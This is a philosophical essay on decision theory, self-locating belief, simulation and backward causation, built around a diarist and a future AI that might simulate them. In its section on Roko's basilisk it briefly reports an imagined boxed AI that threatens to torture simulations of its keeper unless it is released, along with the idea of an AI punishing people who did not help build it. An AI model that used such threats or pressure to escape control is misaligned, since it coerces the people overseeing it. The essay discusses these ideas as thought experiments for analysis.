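Some physicists and philosophers do believe in backward influence in quantum mechanics. Measurements on two particles with a common origin can match in ways that are hard to explain if neither particle affects the other. In 1947 the French physicist Costa de Beauregard suggested that measuring one particle affects the pair earlier, at their source, which in turn affects the other particle. His supervisor, Louis de Broglie, forbade him to publish the idea and relented only some years later, after Richard Feynman had described antiparticles as particles moving backwards in time.

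Modern theories of backward influence reject an assumption behind Bell's theorem, the result usually taken to show that entangled particles influence each other at a distance. Let *λ* be the hidden state of a particle before a measurement and *α* the setting that an experimenter chooses later. The assumption is that *P*(*λ* | *α*) = *P*(*λ*), meaning that the earlier state doesn't depend on the later choice. In *Does Time-Symmetry Imply Retrocausality?* (2010), the philosopher Huw Price argues that treating the two directions of time alike implies backward influence, given some further assumptions. He accepts that several familiar interpretations of quantum mechanics reject those assumptions.

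People who believe that later events can affect the past often cite the delayed-choice quantum eraser, an experiment from 2000. It detects one photon of a pair 8 nanoseconds before the other, and the first photon's behaviour seems to depend on how the equipment later detects its partner. Standard quantum mechanics predicts the same results without assuming any influence on the past. The mathematician David Ellerman has argued that people who see such an influence in the experiment wrongly assume the photon was in a definite state before anyone measured it.

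Black's objection does not apply to backward influence of this sort, because nobody can look at the earlier hidden state and then arrange for the wrong measurement without disturbing that state. The objection still applies to the diaries, since anyone can find out whether they burned without affecting the outcome.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports no good evidence that anyone can send a signal into the past. Critics of models with backward influences find this suspicious, because the influences would have to cancel out exactly to leave nothing an experimenter could use. They compare this to a contraceptive pill that can cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. The two effects might balance perfectly, but that would be an odd coincidence. Defenders reply that in the quantum case the laws of nature could guarantee the balance. Either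 way, the AI would have to send at least one bit into the past (publish or burn), and these models don't offer a way to do that.

They also concern later measurements on the particles themselves or on their partners. The AI of 2100, by contrast, runs a program on new hardware, using facts from the record. Its copy may reproduce the pattern of the diarist's brain in every detail, but running it doesn't measure anything in that brain, and the resemblance doesn't physically connect the two.

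### Which way each dependence runs

The table changes one thing at a time in the diarist's case and keeps everything earlier fixed.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| In 2026, the diarist burns the diaries instead of publishing them | The AI treats the copy badly, and has less evidence from which to build it |
| In 2100, the AI is kind to the copy of a diarist who burned the diaries | The diaries stay burned |
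| In 2100, the AI builds a more accurate copy | The diarist's choice stays the same |
| In 2026, the diarist comes to believe that the AI will reward publication | The diarist may publish |
| After 2026, humanity never builds the AI | The diarist's belief and choice stay the same |

In the first row, the diarist has a reason to take the copy into account, even under causal decision theory. The copy's life comes after the diarist's choice and depends on it, whereas in Newcomb's problem the box is already full or empty when the chooser acts. A diarist who cares what happens to the copy can publish for its sake, much as parents save for a child who hasn't been born yet.

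The strength of this reason depends on what the diarist values and expects. Let *b* be the value to the diarist of the privacy gained by burning the diary, *G* the value of a copy with a good life, and *B* the (negative) value of a copy with a bad one. Let *p* be the chance, if the diarist publishes the diary, that an AI builds a copy and follows its rule, and *q* the same chance if the diarist burns it. Publishing is then worth *pG*, and burning is worth *b* + *qB*.

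Suppose that *b* is 15, *G* is 1,000, *B* is −1,000, and both chances are 1%. Publishing is worth 10 and burning is worth 15 − 10 = 5, so the diarist should publish. But if burning destroyed so much evidence that the AI couldn't build any copy, *q* would be zero, burning would be worth 15, and the diarist should burn. A threat against the copy can therefore backfire, because the forbidden act may be the best way to prevent the copy.

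None of this requires any influence from 2100, because the diarist acts on an estimate of what the AI will do, and the estimate may be wrong.

### Beliefs about the future

On the causal view, a future AI can affect the diarist's choice only through what the diarist believes about it. Suppose two histories are identical until 2090, after which engineers build the AI in one and a war stops them in the other. The diarist hears the same rumours about the AI in both, worries about them just as much, and makes the same decision. The rumours influenced that decision, and the people who spread them deserve the credit or the blame.

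The belief may still be good evidence of what will happen. If a laboratory in 2026 is openly working towards such an AI, its work might cause both the diarist's belief and, much later, the AI. Similarly, a falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm because low pressure causes both. Sabotaging the laboratory in 2050 would prevent the AI but would not change what the diarist had believed.

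Dummett argued that the father's prayer makes sense if God knew at the time of the shipwreck that the father was going to pray. Such foreknowledge is stronger than a forecast. If human beings had it too, a person could act now in order to have influenced someone earlier who knew the act was coming. Dummett didn't pursue the idea, but the AI would need something close to it. The diarist's belief would have to come from the AI's actual behaviour in 2100, whereas a real diarist has only the evidence available in 2026.

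### What such beliefs have done

People have already acted on beliefs about AIs that don't exist. The best-known case began on 23 July 2010, when Roko Mijic, a user of LessWrong, posted an argument that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't work to create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the site, called Mijic an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that can kill with a look.

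Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) tries to correct the story that grew up around the argument. Other LessWrong users quickly rejected it. Mijic had offered it as a reason not to build such an AI, though later retellings often turned it into an appeal for donations. Yudkowsky explained afterwards that he hadn't thought Mijic was right, but was shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that could get people tortured would publish it. Bensinger blames much of the legend on the ban, which left the site's users little opportunity to say what they thought while rumours spread elsewhere.

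People disagree about how much distress the argument caused. Mijic's post mentioned someone who had nightmares about it, and Mijic later regretted ever learning about the ideas involved. A commenter under Bensinger's post remembers one person who was "hideously upset" and prone to anxiety and obsession. In 2014 the journalist David Auerbach wrote in Slate that LessWrong users were "freaked out", but Bensinger objects that the article doesn't establish how many of them, if any, believed the argument. Gwern, a long-standing user, thought that only a few took it very seriously. These mostly second-hand accounts make it likely that a few people suffered, but they don't show that the whole community panicked.

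The New York Times reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, associated with a group called the Zizians, had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota had written on her blog that she came to believe a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. This is good evidence that she took such a threat seriously, but much weaker evidence about what the belief made her do, since it was one of many unusual beliefs in that circle.

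The idea has had happier effects too. The musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video. Elon Musk contacted her three years later after thinking of the same pun, which is how their relationship began, according to Vice.

The hope of being reconstructed can change people's behaviour, just as fear can. Chalmers wrote about reconstruction partly so that a later AI would reconstruct him, and Turchin urges people to preserve data about themselves for the same purpose. Anyone who follows this advice leaves behind more letters and recordings, which may affect how good a copy an AI could one day make. Those records will exist even if no such AI is ever built.

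A threat could also work without any claim to affect the past. Another commenter under Bensinger's post imagines an AI locked inside a computer that demands to be let out. The AI says that if its keeper refuses, it will create and torture billions of simulations of the keeper, and that the keeper might already be one of them. The causal view provides no argument against this last possibility, because it assumes that the person making the choice is the original.

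## The view that you may be the simulated person

A perfect copy of the diarist, back at the fireplace with a match in its hand, would wrongly assume that it was the original. If the copy can't tell that it's a copy, the original can't rule out being one either, so each has to allow for both possibilities.

If the chooser is the copy, the choice happens in 2100, inside the simulation, though the chooser believes it is an earlier year. The AI responds to the choice afterwards, so nothing has to travel backwards in time for the choice to matter.

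The diarist's case needs two changes before this can work. First, the AI has to judge the copy by the copy's own choice. So far, it has looked up what the original did and treated the copy accordingly, so the copy can't earn a better life by choosing differently. Second, the AI has to put the copy through the decision again, with the fire, the diaries and the apparent date all in place. If the copy instead wakes up in 2100 and is told how it will be treated, it knows that it's a copy, and a diarist who hasn't had that experience can conclude that they are the original.

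### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) gives the standard example. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He receives a message in which the Philosophy Defense Force says it has just made a duplicate of Dr. Evil, called Dup, and put him in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup goes through the steps of deactivating the battlestation and surrendering within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

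The Force cannot hurt Dr. Evil himself. Before the message came, he might have reasoned that it didn't matter how often his enemies duplicated him, because he knew who he was and didn't care what happened to duplicates. Elga thinks this reasoning fails once Dr. Evil has read the message. Whoever reads it knows that two people are in exactly this state of mind, and that both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind though only one of them did. He should therefore be unsure which of them he is, and since his plans aren't worth the risk of torture, he should surrender.

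Elga uses the story of O'Leary to answer the objection that Dr. Evil remembers being Dr. Evil and that people should trust their memories. O'Leary spends a night in the locked trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he remembers no earlier awakening. He cannot infer from this whether it is 1:00 or 2:00, because he would remember none at 2:00 either.

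Dr. Evil can still trust his memories as an accurate record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but they don't establish that he is the person it happened to. Elga compares this to having someone else's childhood memories transplanted into your head, including one of a beloved one-eyed teddy bear. You could be equally confident that somebody once held such a bear and that it wasn't you.

### The principle and its proof

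Being unsure is not yet the same as giving each possibility a credence of one half. To get there, Elga defends a principle of indifference. It concerns the predicaments that a person might be in, where a predicament specifies everything about the world and also who and when in that world one is. Two predicaments deserve equal credence if they meet two conditions:

1. They belong to the same possible world, so that they differ at most in who one is or what time it is.
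2. They are subjectively indistinguishable, with the same apparent memories and experiences that feel just the same.

The first condition keeps the principle from leading directly to general scepticism. A lone brain in a vat, in a universe with nothing else in it, could have exactly your experiences. But that universe is a different possible world from the ordinary one, and Elga calls it absurd to give the two equal credence. He thinks you can reasonably have a strong bias against the world being like that, but not about which of two people you are in a world you know contains both.

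Elga borrows an illustration from the philosopher Hartry Field. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that many of these brains are in exactly his state of mind, then under the principle he should be confident that he is one of them.

The proof concerns a man called Al. Researchers duplicate Al while he sleeps, and in the morning he and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Al knew the plan in advance. Elga adds a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which the researchers toss during the night and which makes no difference to the duplication. On waking, Al could be in any of four predicaments. Call them *HA* (heads, and he is Al), *HD* (heads, and he is the duplicate), *TA* and *TD*. Elga makes three claims about the credences Al should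 have:

1. *P*(heads) = 10%, because Al knew the odds before he went to sleep and has learned nothing about the toss since.
2. *P*(heads | *HA* or *TA*) = 10%, because finding out that he is Al would tell him nothing about the coin.
3. *P*(heads | *HA* or *TD*) = 10%.

Here each predicament's name stands for Al's credence in it. The second and third claims give *HA*/(*HA* + *TA*) = *HA*/(*HA* + *TD*), so *TA* and *TD* are equal. Al's credence in tails is 90%, so *TA* and *TD* are 45% each. By the second claim, *HA* is a ninth of *TA*, or 5%, which leaves 5% for *HD*. Al's credence that he is Al is therefore *HA* + *TA* = 5% + 45% = 50%.

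The third claim is the controversial one, and Elga supports it with another version of the story. This time the researchers let only one person wake up. If the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they wake the duplicate and put Al into a coma. Whoever wakes knows at once that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. The third claim assumes exactly this information.

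According to Elga, the person who wakes should still think there is a 10% chance that the coin landed heads. Somebody was going to wake in exactly this state however the coin landed, so waking up is no evidence about the toss. If Al trusted his memories instead, he would conclude that he had survived and that the coin had therefore landed heads. The duplicate would have concluded the same, so Al could have known the night before that whoever woke up would be confident of heads, even though the chance of heads was only 10%.

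Elga was not entirely comfortable with the result, because it meant that the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by installing hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same state of mind as his and each to be tortured if it surrendered. When he read the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of these brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions.

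### A simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem

The same uncertainty can make a causal decision theorist take one box in Newcomb's problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed the idea on his blog, and *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a post on LessWrong, works it out with numbers. It assumes that the predictor makes its prediction by simulating the chooser. Events then happen in this order:

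1. The predictor scans the chooser and runs a simulation, which faces two boxes and believes that the prediction has already been made.
2. The simulation chooses.
3. The predictor fills the real opaque box, or leaves it empty, according to what the simulation chose.
4. The original chooses.

The simulation's choice affects what goes into the box, and the original's doesn't. Neither of them knows which one they are.

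Let *c* be the chooser's credence in being the simulation. If the chooser is the simulation, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the original's opaque box, and the original collects it whatever they do next. If the chooser is the original, taking both boxes gains $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

*c* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *c*) × $1,000,

which is true whenever *c* is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The post uses a credence of 50% and treats each unknown choice or prediction as equally likely to go either way. On those assumptions, one-boxing is worth $750,250 and two-boxing $250,750.

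The post applies the idea to a second puzzle, called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Once you have seen tails, you seem to have no causal reason to pay. But if the predictor runs its simulation only after heads, you may be that simulation when you hear the request, and paying would then earn the original you $1,000,000. By the same calculation as before, paying is worthwhile if the chance that you are the simulation is above about 0.01%.

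A commenter under the post objected that a theory in which choices affect earlier predictions is no longer causal decision theory. The reply was that no choice affects anything earlier, because the simulation and the original are two people who make separate decisions at different times. Another commenter compared the chooser to someone who knows from family stories that they descend from a famous person, but not whether they are the grandchild or the great-grandchild. Causal decision theory can handle that kind of uncertainty, so it seems it should also handle uncertainty about whether you are the original or the simulation.

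One weaker point is the argument's assumption that a reliable predictor must be running a detailed simulation. The post's defense is that a chooser could otherwise base the decision on some mental process that the predictor had failed to model. But Newcomb's problem only needs a predictor that does slightly better than chance, and a questionnaire might be enough for that. A questionnaire doesn't simulate the chooser, so the person facing the boxes could not be the predictor's simulation, and a causal decision theorist should go back to taking both boxes.

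The simulated chooser also has to care about the original's money. According to the post, this may be where the theory fails. A simulation that the predictor will switch off in a moment has no use for money, and might not care whether the original gets rich. If it values each of the original's dollars at a tenth of a cent, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 50%. If it doesn't value the original's money at all, it has no reason to take one box at any credence.

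Dr. Evil's case doesn't depend on this assumption, because the Force tortures the same person who refuses to surrender. The diarist's case doesn't depend on it either if the AI judges the copy by the copy's own choice. A completely selfish diarist would then still have a reason to publish.

### Objections to the principle

All of this requires the chooser to assign some probability to being the copy, and critics have disputed Elga's argument that this probability should be one half.

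In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022) argue that the proof is circular. They deny that the person who wakes in the coma case has learned nothing about the coin. Al knew who he was when he went to sleep, but the person who wakes doesn't know whether he is Al or the duplicate. He does know that he is Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails, so his view of the coin should depend on how confident he is that he is Al.

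Suppose that Al, in the version where both people wake, would be 90% confident of being Al. In the coma case, Bayes' theorem then puts his credence in heads at

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

His credence in heads stays at 10% only if he begins with equal credences in being Al and being the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove. Elga could reply that it would be strange to know in advance that whoever wakes will put heads at 50% when the coin is heavily biased towards tails, but Azhar and colleagues find no inconsistency in this. They still consider indifference a reasonable default when nothing favours either possibility, and they agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

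In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) thinks the default itself is a mistake. He separates risk from uncertainty, following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette spin is risky because we have good reason to give each number a particular probability, while the price of copper in twenty years is uncertain because we have no such reason. Weatherson considers it uncertain, in this sense, whether one is Al or the duplicate, and he objects to deriving a precise probability from ignorance alone. He would represent Al's state of mind by a range of credences, say from 0.2 to 0.8, and this still treats the two possibilities alike because both get the same range.

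On his account, the coma case turns a risk into an uncertainty. He compares it to a bet on a horse race. Mack rolls a fair die and backs the horse with that number. Jane knows how he chose but knows nothing about the horses, and she learns from the sound of a party next door that Mack has won. Before that, she could put the chance that the die landed on two at one in six. Now she knows it landed on two only if horse number two won, and she has no idea how likely that was. Similarly, Al could put the chance of heads at 10% until the coin's outcome became tied to the question of who he is.

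However, a range of credences may make little difference to what people should do. Every credence between 20% and 80% is far above 0.1%, so a chooser with that range should still take one box if they care about the original's money. The recommendation becomes unclear only if the range extends almost to zero. Weatherson allows for ranges that wide, but he doesn't say that Dr. Evil's must be that wide.

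Weatherson also shows that indifference leads to problems with infinities. If Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and numbers them, indifference gives each number a probability of zero. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because she certainly has one of the numbers, so their probabilities should add up to one. He also constructs a case in which the mere possibility of infinitely many duplicates causes a similar problem. These cases count against the principle as a universal law of reason, but they're less worrying for a diarist who wonders about one copy, or a thousand.

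Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, raises the more radical objection that no assignment of credences in Dr. Evil's situation is rationally compelling. Adlam distinguishes this situation from ordinary uncertainty about where or when one is. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, some biological process determined when you woke up, and facts about that process can guide your credences. But no process put you into Dr. Evil rather than Dup. A complete description of the world would mention both of them, but it would contain no fact that could make one credence better than another.

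Adlam then asks what such credences are for. In *Questioning Self-Location* (2026), a short summary of the argument, scientists make seven duplicates of you and dye each one's hair a different colour of the rainbow. Each duplicate has to bet on its hair colour before seeing a mirror. If the duplicates want to maximise their total winnings, they should act as though all seven colours were equally likely. But if they learn that the red-haired one will die shortly afterwards, they might prefer to bet in a way that benefits only the other six, which amounts to giving red hair a credence of zero. The credences follow from their decision about whose winnings matter, and no experiment could correct them. Adlam concludes that the credences simply measure how much one cares about each duplicate, and that no one is rationally required to care about one thing rather than another.

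Adlam also rejects Elga's proof, but at a different step from Azhar and colleagues, who accept that the coma case shows what Al should think given "*HA* or *TD*" but dispute the figure of 10%. Adlam accepts a definite credence in the coma case, where the two remaining possibilities belong to different worlds and the coin decides between them. However, Adlam thinks it is a mistake to apply that credence to a case in which both people are awake.

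If Adlam is right, Dr. Evil can feel sure he isn't the duplicate and ignore the message without being irrational. But so can Dup, and if Dup ignores the message, the Force will torture him.

Recent work has continued the argument in both directions. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) extends similar doubts from quantum mechanics to the simulation hypothesis, concluding that there is probably no rationally compelling way to derive probabilities there either. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine the drawbacks of replacing indifference with a bias against believing that one's own experiences are massively deceptive.

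Someone might understandably want a bias toward believing they are not simulated. Suppose a scientific theory suggested that most people with exactly your evidence were living in simulations. Under indifference, which treats you as equally likely to be any of those people, you could not accept the theory and also believe that you were one of the ordinary few. You would have to reject it or conclude that you were probably living in a simulation.

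But the bias creates its own puzzles. Suppose your eyes are closed, and you know that when you open them you will see a wall that looks red. You think there is a 1% chance that it only looks red because of trick lighting. If you give deceived observers a tenth of the weight you give undeceived ones, your credence in trick lighting falls to about 0.1% when you open your eyes and see the red you expected. You could even open your eyes to become more confident that the lighting is normal. Dogramaci and colleagues also describe a version of the bias that makes some people 65% confident that an untossed fair coin will land heads. They know of no principled way to define "deceived" that avoids such results.

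These problems count against a rule that requires bias, but they count less against Adlam, who argues only that no rule is compulsory. Indifference is a natural default, but nobody has proved it, and the alternatives also have awkward consequences.

### How much of this applies to the diarist

The diarist can have a reason to publish even if their credence *c* that they are the copy is far below 50%. Suppose that privacy matters only if the diarist is the original, and keep the earlier figures of 15 for privacy, 1,000 for a good life for the copy and −1,000 for a bad one. Publishing is then better when *c* × 2,000 > (1 − *c*) × 15, which is true if *c* is above about 0.7%.

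Dr. Evil knows that a duplicate of him exists because he has a message from a source that never misleads. Without such a message, the diarist can have at most some credence *q* that an AI will one day create *n* perfect copies of them at the fireplace. Elga's principle covers how to divide one's credence among the people in a given world, but not how the number of people in a world should affect one's credence that the world is real.

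Philosophers argue about this second question using a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first awakening before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because tails produces twice as many awakenings. Elga is a thirder. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) reaches the same answer by a separate analysis and presents this as support for his reasoning. Adlam leans towards a version of the halfer view.

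If the diarist reasons as a halfer and leaves the odds between worlds unchanged, the diarist's credence in being a copy is *q* × *n*/(*n* + 1). A thirder gives more weight to worlds with more people in the diarist's position, so the credence becomes *qn*/(*qn* + 1).

| Chance that the AI makes the copies | Number of perfect copies | Halfer's credence in being a copy | Thirder's credence in being a copy |
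|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.01% | 9% |

With a 1% chance of a single copy, the halfer falls just short of the 0.7% threshold and the thirder just passes it. The last column also shows that a thirder could become almost certain of being a copy, however unlikely the story about the AI, if the AI in the story made enough copies. That is hard to believe, and it gives a diarist some reason to distrust the thirder's rule.

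The table assumes perfect copies because Elga's second condition requires them. But an AI that worked from the record would have to invent whatever the record left out. The diarist may remember an afternoon that nobody wrote about, while the copy would remember an invented one instead. The two would then be in distinguishable states, so the principle wouldn't require equal credence.

An argument by small steps from perfect copies to rough ones also fails. In another of Weatherson's cases, Dr. Evil puts a thousand identical Dakotas in a thousand coloured cells. The colours change gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, so each cell looks the same as its neighbours. If each Dakota had to give equal credence to being in any two neighbouring cells, one who could see green walls would have to take seriously the idea that she was in the red cell. Weatherson suggests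 counting two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from all the same predicaments. Under that definition, the 50% credence for a perfect copy doesn't extend through a series of slightly worse copies to a bad one.

Even if the copies are imperfect, though, the diarist can't rule out being one. A copy with an invented afternoon would remember it as vividly as the original remembers the real one. The diarist knows which afternoon they remember, but not whether it happened to the original or an AI made it up. This is now a question about what the world is like. Adlam's objection doesn't apply to such questions, which ordinary evidence can help answer. Elga's principle doesn't apply either, and he thinks a default bias against sceptical hypotheses about the world is reasonable. Adlam adds that if simulated and unsimulated people have different experiences, their relative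 numbers matter much less, and one can instead ask directly whether experiences like one's own are compatible with being simulated.

The dates may also matter, because the original lives in 2026 and the copy in 2100, while Dr. Evil and Dup exist at the same time. Elga's principle covers both cases, since he applies it to O'Leary at 1:00 and at 2:00. But David Builes argues in *Center indifference and skepticism* (2024) that how we should apply such a principle depends on our metaphysics, and that eternalism, the view that the past and future are as real as the present, threatens to lead to scepticism about the external world. Dogramaci and colleagues report that Builes prefers something like a version restricted to people who exist at the same time, because he thinks only the present exists. Under that restriction, the diarist wouldn't have to give equal credence to being a copy in 2100,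 however good the copy was. An eternalist diarist therefore has more reason to worry about being simulated than one who thinks only the present exists.

### How high the credence could be

In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), the astronomer David Kipping estimated the probability that we are living in a simulation of any kind. By Bostrom's count, the vast majority of people are simulated if civilisations run large numbers of ancestor simulations, but nobody knows whether they do. Kipping therefore gave a prior probability of 50% to the hypothesis that somebody creates simulated realities with conscious inhabitants, and 50% to the hypothesis that nobody ever does.

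On the first hypothesis, we are certainly not simulated. On the second, if there are *N* simulated realities and one real one, the chance that ours is simulated is *N*/(*N* + 1). Averaging the two gives

*P*(simulated) = ½ × *N*/(*N* + 1).

This probability is 25% for one simulated reality and 45% for nine. It approaches 50% as *N* grows but never reaches it. Kipping finds that the result hardly changes when he accounts for the fact that we haven't yet created such simulations. If we did create them, we would know that the first hypothesis was false, and the probability that we were simulated would rise to nearly 100%.

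The 50% ceiling comes from the even priors. Someone who began with a 10% credence in the simulation hypothesis would end up just under 10% confident of being simulated. Kipping notes that one could well start below 50%, because the simulation hypothesis is much more complex than the other. Kipping also treats our existence as equally likely on both hypotheses. A thirder would disagree, and from even priors would get *N*/(*N* + 2), which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

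Even a 50% credence in being simulated may not give the diarist enough reason to publish, because the diarist gains only by being a copy that an AI rewards for publishing. Simulated people need not be copies of real people, and most simulators might have no interest in what a copy does with its diaries. Suppose that one simulated person in a hundred is a copy of a real person, and one in a hundred of those copies faces an AI that rewards it for publishing. A 50% credence in being simulated then implies only a 0.005% credence in being a copy with something to gain, far below the 0.7% threshold. These fractions are made up, and nobody has a good way of estimating the real ones.

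### The history that stays as it was

Suppose the diarist finds the argument convincing anyway and publishes. If the diarist is the copy, the diaries are published within the simulation, and the AI gives the copy a good life. The copy's choice doesn't change what the original did in 2026. If the original burned the diaries, they remain burned, and the simulation no longer matches the record.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the simulation before filling the box, so the simulated person's choice can make the original rich. The AI of 2100 runs its simulation 74 years after the original has decided, so the copy's choice can't affect any part of the life the AI used to build it. The choice can still affect anything that comes later, such as the copy's own life and what the AI does next.

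Even if the diarist is the original, the thought that they might be a copy may have changed their mind. Dr. Evil's enemies could strengthen his suspicion that he is a copy by making more duplicates and telling him about them, but the AI cannot tell the diarist anything.

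## The view that a choice and its simulation vary together

A diarist who is sure of being the original may still have a reason to think about the copy. If the two reason in exactly the same way, they can't choose differently, so a diarist who decides to publish can count on the copy to publish as well, even if no signal passes between them. Some decision theorists conclude that the diarist should choose as though deciding for both.

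The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay "Can you control the past?" (2021) gives a simple case. In it, you are a computer program that always gives the same output for the same input, and you want money only for yourself. Someone makes a perfect copy of you, takes it far away and gives you both the same inputs. Each of you can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000. The table shows what you receive.

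| | The copy sends | The copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking the $1,000, because your choice has no effect on the copy's and taking the money leaves you $1,000 better off whatever the copy does. The copy follows the same advice, so you each get $1,000. Carlsmith thinks this is clearly the wrong choice. The copy is bound to do what you do, so you either both take the $1,000 or both send, and sending pays a thousand times as much. If you each had a whiteboard, you could put any words you liked on the copy's board by writing them on your own. He calls this "acausal control". Leslie (1991) had already called it "quasi-causation" in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw*. In his example, you kill a bird with a stone and so ensure that your exact duplicate kills one too.

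Carlsmith also considers giving you a blue hat and the copy a red one, so that each of you knows who is who. If the hats don't affect the decision, you still choose alike, and sending is still better. The argument therefore doesn't depend on self-locating uncertainty.

The argument also works across time. Suppose an engineer saves the program's state on Monday, and the program makes its choice on Friday. Anyone who later runs the saved state with Friday's inputs will see it choose the same way. So the program's choice on Friday settles what the Monday state leads to, although that state had only one possible result all along. Carlsmith doesn't think this changes the past. He compares this kind of control to our control over the future in a deterministic world, where the future is just as fixed and we still decide what to do.

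### What evidential decision theory needs

Evidential decision theory (EDT) reaches these conclusions from correlation alone. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box means giving up a sure $1,000, so EDT recommends it when

[*P*(full | one box) − *P*(full | two boxes)] × $1,000,000 > $1,000.

The two probabilities therefore have to differ by more than 0.001. If the predictor is right about each kind of chooser with probability *a*, the difference is *a* − (1 − *a*) = 2*a* − 1, which gives the 50.05% threshold. If the predictor is better at recognising one kind than the other, its two accuracies have to add up to more than 100.1%. A predictor that filled every box would be right about all one-boxers and no two-boxers, a total of 100%, so nobody would have a reason to take just one box.

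The correlation can come from a simulation, a questionnaire or a study of similar people, as long as the choice is still evidence after the chooser accounts for everything they already know. Carlsmith applies this to the past. Someone reading about prison camps in the First World War might hope that the guards were as kind as the surviving evidence allows. The reader and the guards are human, with similar genes, so perhaps being kind today is very slight evidence that the guards were kind. He wonders whether this is a reason to be kind or whether it is crazy to think so, and he leaves open how strong such correlations are.

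Some correlations seem irrelevant to what one should do. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a perfect predictor sends you a letter about termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage to your house. The predictor sends the letter only if either you have no termites and will pay $1,000 on reading it, or you have termites and won't pay. EDT recommends paying, because paying would prove that you have no termites. But paying doesn't keep termites away. People who would pay receive the letter whenever their houses have no termites.

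Elga's (2020) short play *Newcomb University* makes both theories look foolish. Professor Causey works in a building where electrical outlets scan people's brains. If an outlet predicts that someone will touch it, it shocks them if they do and gives them a slightly worse shock if they don't. If it predicts that they won't touch it, it gives no shock, and it plays a pleasant tune if they do. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, so Causey touches every outlet and gets a shock every time, while people who know nothing of decision theory leave the outlets alone and don't get shocked.

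Professor Evidentia is about to give a visitor a shock out of kindness. Last week, a device predicted whether she would do this today, and gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. The visitor tries to tell her what happened, but she puts her fingers in her ears. If she knew, her choice would no longer be evidence about last week, and the shock would be pointless. For the same reason, an AI that followed EDT might avoid the library catalogue in 2100.

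Elga points out that the two professors face essentially the same problem, so anyone who thinks both are irrational needs a rule under which both are. He suspects that our intuitions about at least one of them are wrong.

### What functional decision theory needs

Functional decision theory (FDT) is meant to take account of the correlation between the two programs but not the one between payment and termites. Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which takes a person's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. A brain or computer computes this function much as a calculator computes 6288 + 1048.

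A calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both show 7336 because they do the same calculation, even if their designs differ and neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. If both calculators are pink, that is a coincidence, because buying a green one in Paris wouldn't change the one in Tokyo. Ordinary causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down the number on the Paris calculator would have written a different number if the calculator had shown a different one.

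The three theories all recommend the act *a* with the highest expected value *V*, but they calculate it differently:

- EDT uses *E*(*V* | act = *a*), and lets everything correlated with the act vary with it.
- CDT uses *E*(*V* | do(act = *a*)), where "do" means setting the act and changing only what the act causes.
- FDT uses *E*(*V* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*)), where *F* is the chooser's decision function and *x* its input. Everything that depends on that output changes, including what other systems do if they compute the same function.

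In Carlsmith's case, a program that followed FDT would compare the results of each output its decision function could return. If the function returns "send", the program and its copy both send, and the program gets $1,000,000. If it returns "take", both take, and the program gets $1,000. The program therefore sends. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the chooser corresponds to the copy, so FDT recommends taking one box. Termites don't model anyone's decision, so FDT recommends not paying in response to the letter.

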